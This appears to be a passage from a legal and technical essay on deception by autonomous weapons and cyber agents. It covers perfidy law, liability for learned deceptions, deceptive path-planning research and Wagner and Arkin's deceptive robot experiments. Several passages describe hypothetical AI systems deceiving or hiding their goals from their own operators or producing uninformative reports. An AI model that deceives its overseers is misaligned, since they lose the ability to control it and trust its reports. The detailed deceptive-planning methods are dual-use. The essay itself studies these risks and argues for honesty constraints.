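Kwik and Wiese think an agent is probably allowed to disguise its network as a civilian one for purely defensive purposes. They compare this to camouflage, since Article 37 forbids feigning civilian status mainly as a way to kill, injure or capture. The comparison is weaker if the hidden servers direct attacks. If an enemy spares a server because it looks civilian, and the server then guides drones that kill its soldiers, the disguise has arguably contributed to the killing.

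Views differ on whether a defensive agent may imitate the enemy's own network. Article 39 bans using enemy signs to shield or protect military operations, as this disguise does, as well as to support an attack. Some read the law as banning them only in support of an attack, which would let a defensive agent use them, but that reading is hard to defend for states that have joined the Protocol.

A state can breach these rules without any individual committing a crime. Under the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, misuse of the red cross is a war crime only if it results in death or serious injury and the perpetrator knew that it could. It is enough that the perpetrator "knew or should have known" that such use was illegal, but this looser test does not extend to knowledge of the facts. An operator who does not know that her network is displaying a red cross can hardly have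 used one knowingly.

### When a learned deception kills

The consequences are more serious if an attacking system learns to send false medical codes. Suppose nobody programmed the carriers in the medical convoy scenario to do this. Engineers trained them in simulation to reach a launch point undamaged, and the carriers learned to send the codes because vehicles that did so drew less fire.

Perfidy requires an intent to betray, which the carriers cannot have. The designer wanted vehicles that would arrive intact, the commander ordered them across a valley, and a state can form an intent only through people like them. If none of them knew about the codes, the killing was not perfidy, although sending the codes may still have breached Article 38.

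If the designer saw the false codes in simulation and kept them because they worked, he chose the deception. So did a commander who knew about them and sent the carriers anyway. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) explain in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that commanders are liable as perpetrators if they launch a weapon knowing that a crime will occur in the ordinary course of events. A commander who had seen the false codes in 95 of 100 test runs would come close to that knowledge, while one who had seen them in only two would have known only of a risk.

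Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, meaning consciously taking such a risk, is enough for a war crime. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) cites an ICRC commentary that counts a person as acting wilfully if he is uncertain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". The International Criminal Court normally requires intent or knowledge, and Buchan and Tsagourias cite a 2012 judgment of the court as excluding recklessness. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) identifies the hard case as a soldier who has reason to doubt that a system will obey the law but is not certain that it will break it.

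Jain writes about attacks on civilians, but recklessness is even harder to apply to perfidy, because the definition of perfidy includes the intent to betray. Foreseeability is an even lower standard than recklessness. An officer who failed to foresee a false signal may have been careless, but he did not invite anyone's trust in order to betray it. White, Kwik and Velenczei leave open what standard should apply to people who deploy systems that can discover such tactics.

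Prosecutors rarely have direct evidence of intent, so courts infer it from what people did. Jain describes how the Yugoslavia tribunal did this for the shelling of Sarajevo's Markale market on 5 February 1994. The judges found that the shell had come from territory held by Bosnian Serb forces and that whoever fired it had aimed at the market. Because there were no military targets nearby, they concluded that the attackers had targeted civilians intentionally or recklessly. A prosecutor could make a similar argument from test logs that showed the false codes and from a decision to deploy the carriers unchanged.

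That argument would succeed only if intent were the only reasonable explanation, but with a learning system there is another. White, Kwik and Velenczei point out in their Lieber Institute article that a state might call the deception an unforeseen by-product of training. As with the engineered noise, testing that claim would require the system or its design records, which an enemy is unlikely to hand over during a war.

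### Is anyone to blame for deploying it?

Crootof expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and argues that in such cases nobody should face criminal liability. Lawyers call the result an accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) defends the idea against Kevin Jon Heller, who compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of people. Heller's comparison is reasonable for a misidentified target, since a soldier who shoots a civilian by honest mistake does not commit a war crime either, but it doesn't work for perfidy, because soldiers do not feign surrender by accident. As Kwik and Wiese note, misusing a protective sign used to require human knowledge and at least tacit approval. Learning systems could therefore open a new gap.

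But one can argue that anyone who deploys a system known to find such tricks is at fault for deploying it. This argument has become stronger since Kwik and Wiese published their warning. A designer who now lets an agent choose any identity, and rewards it for avoiding attacks, can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the result.

Several lawyers would turn that fault into criminal liability through command responsibility, which makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that a commander could be liable for violations she should have known about. Buchan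 and Tsagourias take a similar view of autonomous cyber weapons, and add that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon they had not tested or whose behaviour they could not reliably predict.

These proposals differ in how far they would extend liability. Scharf and Bazzy would count developers and procurement officers as commanders too. Buchan and Tsagourias would include a programmer only in exceptional cases where the programmer shares control over how the weapon operates, because influence alone does not amount to command.

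Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the analogy between a weapon and a subordinate. He argues that command responsibility concerns relations between people, and a commander cannot discipline a weapon or send it for trial. The doctrine also requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do because it cannot form the necessary intent. Buchan and Tsagourias think the machine's outward conduct is enough. They compare this to a case where a soldier is excused, for example because of diminished mental capacity, but his commander remains liable. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can form criminal intent.

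Spadaro's position is the stronger one for perfidy. A weapon's attack on civilians is unlawful even if nobody intended it, but perfidy requires an intent to betray. Without that intent, a false signal followed by a killing is not perfidy, so the commander had no perfidy to prevent. She may still be at fault for fielding a dangerous system, but that is a different wrong, which armies could address through military discipline or a new offence. Article 86 of the Protocol, as quoted in an ICRC factsheet, already provides for "penal or disciplinary responsibility" when superiors fail to act.

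### What the state answers for

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not a court convicts anyone. It may have to stop the conduct and pay compensation, but state responsibility carries no prison sentence. Jain thinks it is the better option when no individual can be held criminally responsible, because it enforces the rules without labelling someone a war criminal for an outcome he did not intend. The standard of proof may also be lower than the criminal standard of beyond reasonable doubt. Some lawyers would attribute a cyberattack to a state on a preponderance of the evidence.

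State responsibility works well for the false red cross on a server. The state's agent displayed the emblem, so the state breached Article 38 and must take it down. State responsibility works less well for the carriers because intent to betray is part of the state's own obligation under Article 37. Unless someone acting for the state had that intent, the state did not commit perfidy either. The victims' government could still complain about the misuse of medical signals, but that complaint would not cover the killings themselves.

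### Why the machine's report matters

An accurate report can give operators and commanders the knowledge they lacked when the system first used the trick. If the cyber agent reports that six servers now identify themselves as Red Cross servers, its operator knows about the misuse, and if she leaves the disguise in place because it works, she has chosen it. A commander who reads that her carriers sent medical codes, and sends the carriers out again unchanged, can hardly deny that she means to exploit the enemy's restraint. Spadaro's objection then no longer matters, because the commander is answering for her own decision and nobody has to treat the machine as her subordinate.

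A system's report can establish an operator's knowledge only if she can understand it. Buchan and Tsagourias would infer knowledge if a weapon reported its selected targets to its commander before attacking them. They would not do so if the reports were incomplete, unintelligible or too large to manage. A log entry that reads "host identity parameters updated on six nodes" might be accurate, but an operator would not learn from it that her network was displaying a red cross.

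The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) warns that an agent could adopt a protected disguise before its operator notices. A report sent afterwards comes too late to prevent the first misuse, but the commander still learns from it that the system does this.

According to Médecins Sans Frontières' *Duty of commanders*, a commander who learns that people under her control are about to break the law must take the steps necessary to prevent it. Buchan and Tsagourias apply this duty to autonomous cyber weapons. The commander may have to get the software rewritten, switch the weapon off or withdraw it until it is repaired. If the weapon is running inside an enemy's closed network, where she cannot reach it, they suggest she may have to warn the enemy.

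The law limits how far a commander can avoid responsibility by choosing not to know. Article 86 also covers superiors who had information from which they should have drawn the right conclusion, and the Rome Statute's "should have known" test can apply to those who failed to ask. Buchan and Tsagourias say a commander cannot plead ignorance of technology, and a fault seen in a training exercise can be enough to put her on notice. Scharf and Bazzy add that she must seek out information reasonably available to her and not simply accept what the system recommends.

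But these tests all belong to command responsibility, and if Spadaro is right, they do not apply to a machine's conduct. A commander whose system reports nothing would then be harder to convict than one whose system reports everything, which gives armies a bad reason to prefer systems that report little. Requiring every system to record each identity it assumes, in words its operator can understand, would remove much of that advantage.

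## Planning that misleads an enemy and informs an ally

A log of false signals helps an operator after the event, but she and nearby friendly units may also need to understand a system while it is acting. The enemy may then be jamming its radio or using its transmissions to find it, so friendly observers have to infer its goal mainly from its movements, which the enemy may also be watching. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, have studied whether the same actions can inform one observer and mislead another. They have found plans that do this in simple settings, under conditions that a battlefield may not meet.

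### Deceptive paths and the observer's beliefs

In *deceptive path planning*, an agent travels to one of several possible goals while hiding which one it is heading for. The planner works out a whole route, whereas Wagner and Arkin's outcome matrices list the payoffs of single choices. The agent can *exaggerate*, by moving as if towards a decoy goal, or stay *ambiguous*, by making all the goals look about equally likely for as long as possible.

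Both tactics require a model of how the observer draws conclusions. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, assume an observer who expects the agent to take cheap routes to its goal, though not perfectly cheap ones. A goal therefore becomes more probable to him as the agent gets closer to it. In simplified form:

probability of a goal ∝ prior probability × exp(progress towards the goal ÷ α)

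Progress is how much the remaining cost of reaching the goal has fallen since the agent set out, and α is how much inefficiency the observer expects.

Suppose a drone starts 10 kilometres from a bridge and 10 kilometres from a depot, and the observer thinks the two equally likely targets. Later it is 6 kilometres from the bridge and 8 from the depot. If each kilometre counts as one unit and α is 1, the observer gives the bridge a probability of 88 per cent. If α is 4, he gives it only 62 per cent. An observer who expected aimless wandering would stay at 50 per cent whatever the drone did. Savas and colleagues found that their planner takes the shortest path against such an observer, because he has no expectations to exploit.

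The planner gives each step a penalty based on these probabilities. For exaggeration, the penalty is 1 plus the probability of the true goal minus that of the likeliest decoy. If the drone's true goal is the depot, its position near the bridge has a penalty of 1 + 0.12 − 0.88, or 0.24, while a position equally close to both goals would have a penalty of 1. For ambiguity, the penalty is the sum of the differences between the goals' probabilities, so it is zero at the position equally close to both. The planner uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the strategy with the lowest total penalty while keeping the chance of reaching the true goal as high as possible. It then picks the quickest of the equally deceptive strategies, because the agent could otherwise loiter wherever the penalty is zero.

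Savas and colleagues tested exaggerated routes on 320 people recruited online. Each person saw part of one route across a small grid and guessed which of two goals the agent was heading for. The planner's route produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path, and twice as often as an older method that improves a route through small local changes. It did about as well as simply visiting the decoy first. In a second study, with 240 people and four goals, it did better than visiting the decoy first, but it beat the older method only when the researchers also counted people's second guesses.

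Deception also takes time. In a simulation with real Manhattan travel times, the agent needed an 80 per cent chance of arriving before a deadline. It went straight to its goal when given 30 minutes, but first detoured towards the decoy when given 40.

*Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a team that divides itself among several targets. In a study of 320 people, exaggeration misled observers more than ambiguity did, and telling participants about the deception made no consistent difference. A general warning may therefore do little to protect an observer, and this could apply to operators as much as to enemies.

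An agent in full view cannot deceive observers about its goal indefinitely, because it eventually has to reach that goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a radius around the true goal within which that goal becomes the most likely one, so the deception can last only until the agent comes within that radius.

Both planners have a single observer, who does not have to be an enemy for the equations to apply. Chen and colleagues mention their group's earlier work on deceiving a supervisor who gives the agent a policy to follow.

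### A friend and an enemy watching the same truck

*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) describes planning for a friendly and a hostile observer at once. In its example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, A1 and A2 from factory A and B1 and B2 from factory B, so it could deliver any of six pairs. Both observers know which packages are at each factory but not which pair the truck will deliver. The ally's barcode database shows which factory each loaded package came from, but not which package it is. The enemy can see that the truck has loaded a package but cannot tell the packages apart.

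Kulkarni and colleagues describe what each observer can perceive with a *sensor model*, which assigns an observation to each pair of an action and the resulting state of the world. Several actions can produce the same observation. For example, loading A1 and loading B1 look identical to the enemy but different to the ally.

An observer's *belief* is the set of states she still considers possible. After each observation, she keeps any state that could have followed from one she already thought possible, through an action that would have produced what she saw, and discards the rest. In the truck example, the beliefs develop like this:

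| What the truck has loaded | Pairs the ally thinks possible | Pairs the enemy thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| One package from factory A | 5 | 6 |
| Both packages from factory A | 1 | 6 |
| One package from each factory | 4 | 6 |

The first package from factory A rules out only the pair B1 and B2 for the ally. A second package from factory A leaves her with one possible pair. If the second package comes from factory B instead, the truck has one from each factory, which leaves her with four possible pairs.

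Kulkarni and colleagues rate a plan by its *goal difference*:

goal difference = (goals the enemy still thinks possible − goals the ally still thinks possible) ÷ (n − 1)

Here n is the number of candidate goals, and dividing by n − 1 makes the best possible score 1 for a problem of any size. Loading both packages from one factory scores (6 − 1) ÷ 5 = 1, and loading one from each factory scores (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.4.

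The truck can get the perfect score only if it is free to deliver two packages from the same factory. If it is ordered to deliver A1 and B1, it can score at most 0.4, because the ally cannot tell A1 from A2.

The planner can also require that the enemy be left with at least k possible goals and the ally with at most j. If all the goals are equally likely at the start and both observers reason perfectly, the enemy's chance of identifying the true goal is at most 1/k, and the ally's is at least 1/j. When the truck loads both packages from factory A, the enemy has a one-in-six chance of naming the right pair, and the ally is certain of it. When the truck loads one package from each factory, the enemy's chance is still one in six, but the ally's falls to one in four.

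### Finding such plans

Kulkarni and colleagues offer two ways to compute a plan. One turns the problem into an integer program, a set of yes-or-no variables linked by constraints. A variable might record whether the truck takes a certain action at step three, or whether the enemy then thinks a certain state is possible. A solver finds the plan with the highest goal difference for a fixed number of steps.

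The other method searches possible actions and stops at the first plan that meets the limits k and j. Three estimates guide the search: how far the agent is from its true goal, how far the enemy's belief is from including enough decoys, and how well the ally's belief excludes the wrong goals. The method starts with a very rough approximation of each observer's belief and refines it only if it finds no plan.

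This search adapts a method that handles one observer at a time, which Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati presented in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018). The paper proves that deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The tests of the two-observer planner covered six domains, with 30 problems in each. In one domain, an agent moved around an eight-by-eight grid. The enemy learned only whether each move was vertical or horizontal, and the ally learned only whether it was north or east, as opposed to south or west. The other domains involved pushing a box, collecting cans for recycling, stacking blocks and two kinds of delivery.

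The integer program scored higher in the three simpler domains, while the search was faster and found shorter plans. The integer program did not run on block stacking or the two delivery domains. The search ran on all three, with average scores of 0.26 for block stacking and 0.24 and 0.36 for the deliveries, though 7 of those 90 problems hit a 20-minute time limit. Each of those problems had five candidate goals, so a score of 0.26 means the enemy had about one more possible goal left to consider than the ally. This advantage is modest, but planners designed for only one kind of observer did worse and sometimes left the enemy better informed than the ally.

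The observers' beliefs in these tests were calculated, and no person watched the plans, so the results do not show whether a human ally would draw the right conclusion in time.

### What the guarantee depends on

The planner must know both observers' sensors, and the sensors must differ. If the ally and the enemy start with the same knowledge and receive the same observations, they reach the same belief, and every plan scores zero. In the truck example, the whole advantage comes from the barcode database. An enemy who stole a copy would narrow six pairs to one, and the perfect score would fall to zero. A military system would similarly depend on an encrypted link, a signal agreed in advance or a viewpoint that the enemy lacks. Armies already try to protect such things, so it is reasonable to assume the ally can have them. The planner will find it much harder to learn what the enemy can see,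 because the enemy has reason to hide it.

An enemy who understands the planner can also infer more than his sensors detect. Suppose he knows that the truck may load any pair of packages and that the planner favors plans with a high goal difference. He can infer that the truck loaded both packages from one factory, which leaves two possible pairs and raises his chance of a correct guess from one in six to one in two. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the general problem, in which an adversary reruns the planning algorithm with each candidate goal and compares the results with what he saw.

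Their remedy is to have the planner draw a random set of k goals that includes the true one, pick one of them at random and plan as if it were the real goal. The planner then looks for a plan that reaches the true goal while producing the same observations. This restores the limit of 1/k even against an enemy with unlimited computing power. They describe this method only for a hostile observer. If an ally were also watching, the planner would have to check that the final plan still pointed her to the true goal.

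The limit also fails if the goals are not equally likely at the start. If the enemy has learned from an informant that one pair is 70 per cent likely, keeping all six pairs possible will not reduce his chance of guessing right to one in six.

Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have to be deliberately less clear to its friends to hide more from its enemies. Suppose there are six candidate goals and two available plans. The first plan leaves the enemy with five possible goals and the ally with two, for a score of 0.6. The second leaves the enemy with three and the ally with one, for a score of 0.4. A planner that maximises the score picks the first plan and leaves the ally unsure. Setting j to 1 rules that plan out, so honesty towards an operator is safer as a fixed limit than as something to be traded against deception. If no plan meets the limit, the system should give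 up some of the deception.

In this model, the enemy and the ally can be left in doubt but never misled, because the sensors are accurate and the observers discard only what the evidence excludes. The true state therefore always remains among those each observer considers possible. In Bell and Whaley's terms, the truck hides the true but does not show the false. Sreedharan and colleagues reserve the word "deception" for making a decoy seem likelier than the truth. A planner that did this would face the harder problem of giving the enemy a false belief without also giving it to the ally, which Kulkarni and colleagues' guarantee does not cover.

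An ally can know a system's goal and still lack an honest account of its actions. An operator usually knows the goal because she set it, but if her reconnaissance drone flies over a village it had orders to avoid, she also needs to know its route. Kulkarni and colleagues' 2018 framework separately addresses the problem of clarifying an agent's actions to someone who already knows its goal, but their two-observer model covers only goals. That model also doesn't provide for telling the ally what the enemy has been led to think.

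The designer specifies which observer is the ally and which is the enemy. If someone swapped the two labels, the same program would hide the goal from the operator and reveal it to the enemy. Keeping the planner honest with the operator therefore depends on controlling who can change the labels. The model also contains no legal rules. If its designers listed a false medical code among the available actions, the planner would send the code whenever that improved the plan. To prevent this, they would have to add legal limits as constraints.

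### When both sides see the same movement

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of misleading an enemy while a friend is also watching. In the paper, a robot crosses a flat area towards one of several goals. Each observer sees only part of the area, and the designer assigns each one a motive from −1 (a committed enemy) to +1 (a full friend).

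A *legibility* score measures how clearly a path reveals the robot's goal. It averages the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal while the robot is in view, giving more weight to early moments than to late ones. The planner seeks a high score for friends and a low one for enemies, weighting each score by the observer's motives. It can hide the goal from an enemy by sending the robot toward a decoy while he is watching or by keeping it out of his sight.

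Their results for three layouts, each with one friend and one enemy, show how much depends on who can see what:

| Layout | Path | Friend's score | Enemy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap | Straight line | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Out of the enemy's sight | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friend's view lies inside the enemy's (motives +1 and −0.25) | Straight line | 0.431 | 0.442 |
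| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Enemy's view lies inside the friend's (motives +0.25 and −1) | Straight line | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the two views only partly overlapped, the planner's path informed the friend better than a straight line would have, and the enemy less well. When one view lay inside the other, the decoy path left both observers worse informed, even in the layout where the friend was given four times the enemy's weight. The enemy still scored slightly higher in that layout. Observers who see nearly the same movement and reason the same way reach nearly the same conclusion, so a path that misleads one also misleads the other.

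These are a few simple layouts without obstacles, and the planner knew exactly where each observer was looking. Real conditions would probably be less favourable. An operator who sees only what the enemy sees is likely to be fooled too, so she needs another source of information, such as a protected message or knowledge of the plan before the machine sets out.

### Learned deception and observers who learn

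Designers can train an agent to deceive through reinforcement learning, rather than compute a deceptive path in advance. They reward the agent for reaching its goal and for keeping an observer wrong or uncertain. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, notes that strategies learned this way have deceived people as well as algorithms. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies learning to a related task, in which the agent earns its reward while protecting a secret from an eavesdropper. It measures success by conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the eavesdropper's observations.

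A deception that works once may fail when the agent repeats it. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents cross grid maps with five possible goals 400 times in a row. On each run, a neural-network observer received roughly the first half of the path and guessed the goal. It then trained on the whole path and the correct goal. Established methods fooled the observer at first, but it soon learned to recognise their fixed patterns. An agent that adjusted its policy after every run also fell behind, because each adjustment responded to the observer's previous guess and the observer had since improved.

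Cao and colleagues therefore added a second level of learning. Their agent adjusts after each run, and after every two runs it also changes the starting point for those adjustments to account for how the observer is likely to learn. It deceived the observer better than the other methods throughout the 400 runs, though its paths were slightly longer. In a second test, simulated pirates chased the agent towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely. They caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the new agent evaded capture best.

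After each run, the agent received the probability that the observer had assigned to each goal, information a real enemy would be unlikely to give. A military system might have to infer these probabilities from where the enemy sent his forces, which would be slower and less reliable.

Other researchers model an observer who knows that he may be facing a trick. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that the usual calculation of an observer's belief assumes he is unaware of this, and that dropping the assumption typically requires game theory. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a game between an attacker with a secret goal and a defender deciding where to put his defences. The attacker mixes shortest and longer paths at random so that neither gives the goal away. The planner in *Value of Information-based Deceptive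 Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) faces an observer who can also interfere with the agent's surroundings. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) extends deception to several agents at once but keeps a passive observer who expects them to take the best route.

This newer work makes the enemy more realistic, but it is not designed to keep an ally informed. Cao and colleagues' agent has no friendly observer. Because the agent keeps changing its routes so that an enemy cannot learn them, an ally would also find it harder to read, unless the ally had information that the enemy lacked.

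A designer could add a reward for keeping the ally informed, much as Yammanuru and colleagues weight their observers by motive. This would be weaker than Kulkarni and colleagues' limit j, just as penalizing the false red cross is weaker than blocking it, because the agent may still leave the ally uninformed whenever deceiving the enemy earns more reward. It might be safer to let a learned policy propose routes and have a separate planner reject any that leaves the ally with more than j possible goals. The check would be only as reliable as the planner's model of what she can see.

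## Experiments with deceptive robots and the people around them

In planning models, each action has its predicted effect. But a physical robot can miss a marker it was supposed to hit, and its observer may be a person who remembers an earlier deception. Researchers have studied both problems in small experiments, at first mostly with robots deceiving other robots. They have also studied how people react when a robot deceives someone it is supposed to help, whose position is closer to an operator's than to an enemy's.

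### Deciding whether to deceive

In Wagner and Arkin's scenario of the overrun base, the robot can hide in any of three corridors, and a soldier can search only one. Wagner and Arkin describe the situation with an *outcome matrix*, a table of what each side gains or loses for every combination of choices. The soldier gains 10 points by finding the robot and loses 10 by searching the wrong corridor, and the robot's points are the reverse. The number 10 is arbitrary.

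The robot's program deceives only if the matrix meets two conditions. The robot's result must vary enough with what the other side does (dependence), and what helps one side must hurt the other (conflict). The program scores the matrix on both, and the conflict score runs from 1, when the two sides' interests coincide, to −1, when they are directly opposed. In Wagner and Arkin's tests, a situation warranted deception if dependence was above 0.49 and the conflict score was below −0.33. A contest in which one player's gain is the other's loss qualified, with a dependence score of 0.5 and a conflict score of −1, but a cooperative task with the same dependence score was ruled out by its conflict score of 1.

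They then generated 1,000 matrices of random numbers, and 191 of them met both conditions. Simulated agents that deceived in those 191 cases earned significantly more on average than agents that never deceived, even when the trick worked only 80 per cent of the time. Wagner and Arkin admit that this result might look trivial, because the simulation assumed that the agents could deceive, and a successful trick simply replaced the victim's matrix with a false one. The result is still useful because it shows that about a fifth of the situations accounted for the whole gain.

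Neither condition refers to the law. The program picks from a list of false signals that its designers supply or it learns. Like the two-observer planner, it would use a forbidden signal, such as a white flag, if that seemed most likely to work. Arkin separately designed an "ethical governor" to block unlawful uses of force, but the hide-and-seek program had no such check.

The conditions also don't require the other party to be an enemy. Suppose a drone's program awards it 10 points for finishing a survey and deducts 10 if its operator recalls it early. The operator has just heard about a ceasefire, so for her the recall is worth 10 and a finished survey −10. The drone's result depends on her decision and their interests conflict, so the rule would permit deceiving her. Wagner and Arkin note that teammates rarely deceive each other, because they want the same thing. This applies to a machine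 and its operator only to the extent that the machine's designers have made its rewards match the operator's wishes.

### Choosing the false signal

Once the program has decided to deceive, it compares two versions of the soldier's choice. The *true matrix* shows what the soldier would really gain from each search. The *induced matrix* shows what the robot needs him to believe. If the robot is hiding on the left, the soldier's points are:

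| | Search left | Search centre | Search right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True matrix | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Induced matrix | −10 | +10 | +10 |

The program produces the second row by subtracting 20 from the number for the search that would expose the robot and adding 20 to the others. No soldier would believe that the robot was in two corridors at once, but the row is only a target, and the robot stays safe if the soldier searches either wrong corridor. The program then looks for the false signal, such as muddy tracks leading to the centre, that brings the soldier's beliefs closest to that target.

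To predict those beliefs, the program needs a model of its victim, including his possible actions, what he values and what he can sense. Wagner and Arkin used a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that links the robot's position to the heat, sound and tracks it would leave. In one calculation, all three signals point to the right-hand corridor. The network gives a 93 per cent probability that the seeker will think the robot is there, and about 3 per cent for each of the other corridors.

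They tested how much this model matters in a simulated game between two robots. The seeker had some combination of infrared, hearing and vision, or no sensors. Before hiding, the hider could ask up to three yes-or-no questions about those sensors, and the seeker always answered truthfully. The hider escaped 78 per cent of the time when it asked no questions and 95 per cent when it asked all three. Seekers without sensors missed it about 66 per cent of the time, as expected from guessing among three corridors.

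To deceive an enemy with a machine, a military needs good intelligence about the enemy's sensors. But the machine will usually have better information about its own side's displays, sensors and procedures than about the enemy's, so if its program ever treated the operator as a target, she would be the easiest person to fool.

### Twenty games of hide-and-seek

Wagner and Arkin also ran the game with two Rovios, small wheeled robots with a webcam on an extendable neck. Coloured markers stood along the paths to three hiding places, and a robot driving to one of them usually knocked some over. The hider and the seeker each first drove to every hiding place ten times and recorded which markers fell. From its own trips, the hider calculated that if only the red marker had fallen, there was a 94 per cent chance that a robot had gone to the centre hiding place.

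In each game, the hider chose a hiding place at random and drove towards a different one to knock over the misleading markers. Once past them, it changed course. The seeker then looked at the markers, worked out the most likely hiding place and searched there.

The hider escaped in 15 of 20 games, the 75 per cent success rate that Georgia Tech announced in 2010 in *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*. By itself, that figure is weak evidence that the deception worked, because a seeker that ignored the markers and guessed would have missed about 13 times in 20. Wagner and Arkin chose not to run a comparison group, arguing that beating a weak one would prove nothing.

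The hider lost five games because its clumsy driving left the wrong signal. In two of them, it tried to knock over the red marker and missed. In the other three, it accidentally hit a marker that gave away its real position. It also left the wrong signal in two games that it won by luck. In the remaining 13 games, it left the signal it intended, and the seeker went to the wrong place every time. A seeker that guessed would miss 13 times in a row only about once in 200 attempts, so the false signal worked when the hider left it correctly.

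The seeker was easy to deceive, however, because its program treated fallen markers as reliable evidence and did not account for the possibility that another robot had knocked them over on purpose. Each game was also separate, so the seeker could not learn from being fooled. The seeker represented an enemy soldier in the scenario, but no person took part in the search.

### Squirrels, birds and evolved signals

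The same laboratory copied a trick from tree squirrels, which bury food and patrol their stores. If a rival is nearby, a squirrel may visit empty sites instead. Shim and Arkin (2012), in *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, simulated a robot that collects items, stores them and patrols the stores. It visits fuller stores more often and waits at each one for one second per item. A competitor robot wanders until it sees the first robot, then goes to steal from any place where the first robot stays long enough. When the first robot detects the competitor, it switches to empty sites.

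In 30 simulated runs, the competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes to start stealing from a deceptive robot, compared with 7.69 minutes in 30 runs against a robot that kept visiting its real stores. Deception delayed the start of stealing by about 35 per cent.

The laboratory later tried the scheme with two real robots, running five trials at each time limit from one to ten minutes. With three minutes to search, the competitor found a store in all five trials without deception and in two of the five with deception. With five minutes or more, it found one every time in both conditions. Arkin suggested in Georgia Tech's *Squirrels and Birds Inspire Researchers to Create Deceptive Robots* (2012) that robots guarding ammunition could use the method to delay an enemy until reinforcements arrived.

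Patrolling an empty depot is a mock operation and therefore a ruse. A military version would need a rule about where the false sites may be, because patrolling a site invites the enemy to raid or bomb it. Shim and Arkin's program gives every empty site an equal chance of a visit. If one of those sites were next to a clinic, the deception might not be perfidious, but it could breach the duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

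The laboratory's other animal model was the Arabian babbler, a bird of the Israeli desert that joins with others to harass, or "mob", a predator until it leaves. Davis (2012), in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, simulated mobs that included bluffers, birds too weak to escape if the predator attacked. The work draws on the handicap principle, the biological theory that signals stay honest when faking them is burdensome enough. Later theorists showed that signals can keep their value even if some of the population bluffs.

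Arkin reports in *Robots that Need to Mislead* that bluffing worked best when the extra birds brought the mob up to the minimum size that drives the predator away, because no birds were then hurt. In smaller mobs, complete honesty kept the most birds alive, because the predator attacked anyway and the bluffers suffered a penalty. When that penalty was smaller, bluffing could reduce deaths even if the predator attacked. Arkin suggests that a threatened robot might similarly pretend it can fight. That would normally be a ruse, because an enemy who retreats from an apparently dangerous machine does so to protect himself, not because he thinks the law protects the machine.

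Feigning weakness needs more careful legal analysis. Shim and Arkin mention the piping plover, which pretends to have a broken wing to lead predators away from its nest. A robot that feigns a breakdown differs legally from a soldier who feigns a wound, because the law protects wounded people but not damaged machines. An enemy who approaches to capture the robot makes the same mistake as the plover's predator, which expects an easy catch. The ruse could become perfidy if the robot also signalled that it had a wounded person on board.

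People designed the tricks in these projects, but in the 2007 study by Floreano and colleagues, the false food signals evolved. Wagner and Arkin report that colonies of genetically similar robots readily evolved cooperative signals, while deceptive ones appeared when the colonies were genetically dissimilar and the experimenters bred the best individuals instead of the best colonies. This finding adds to the simulation by Mitri and colleagues, in which competing robots learned to hide their food. Whether a group of machines learns to deceive its own members may depend on whether training rewards each machine separately or the group as a whole. Military designers could use group rewards to discourage such deception, but those rewards would not stop the machines from jointly deceiving their operator.

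### Fooling the same people repeatedly

In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game* (2019), Ayub, Morales and Banerjee argue that Wagner and Arkin's method cannot deceive people because people remember earlier encounters. They also discuss an experiment by Dragan and others in which a robot arm's deceptive movements fooled people once but stopped working when repeated.

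Ayub and colleagues therefore built a simulated robot that varies how it deceives people. As it heads for one of two targets, it can exaggerate its movement toward the false one, keep its path ambiguous, switch back and forth between the two, or go straight to the real one. It can also add a last-moment turn to a deceptive route. After using one approach, the program becomes less likely to use it again soon and more likely to choose those it has used less. The straight route is honest, but the researchers expected it to mislead people who had learned to look for a trick.

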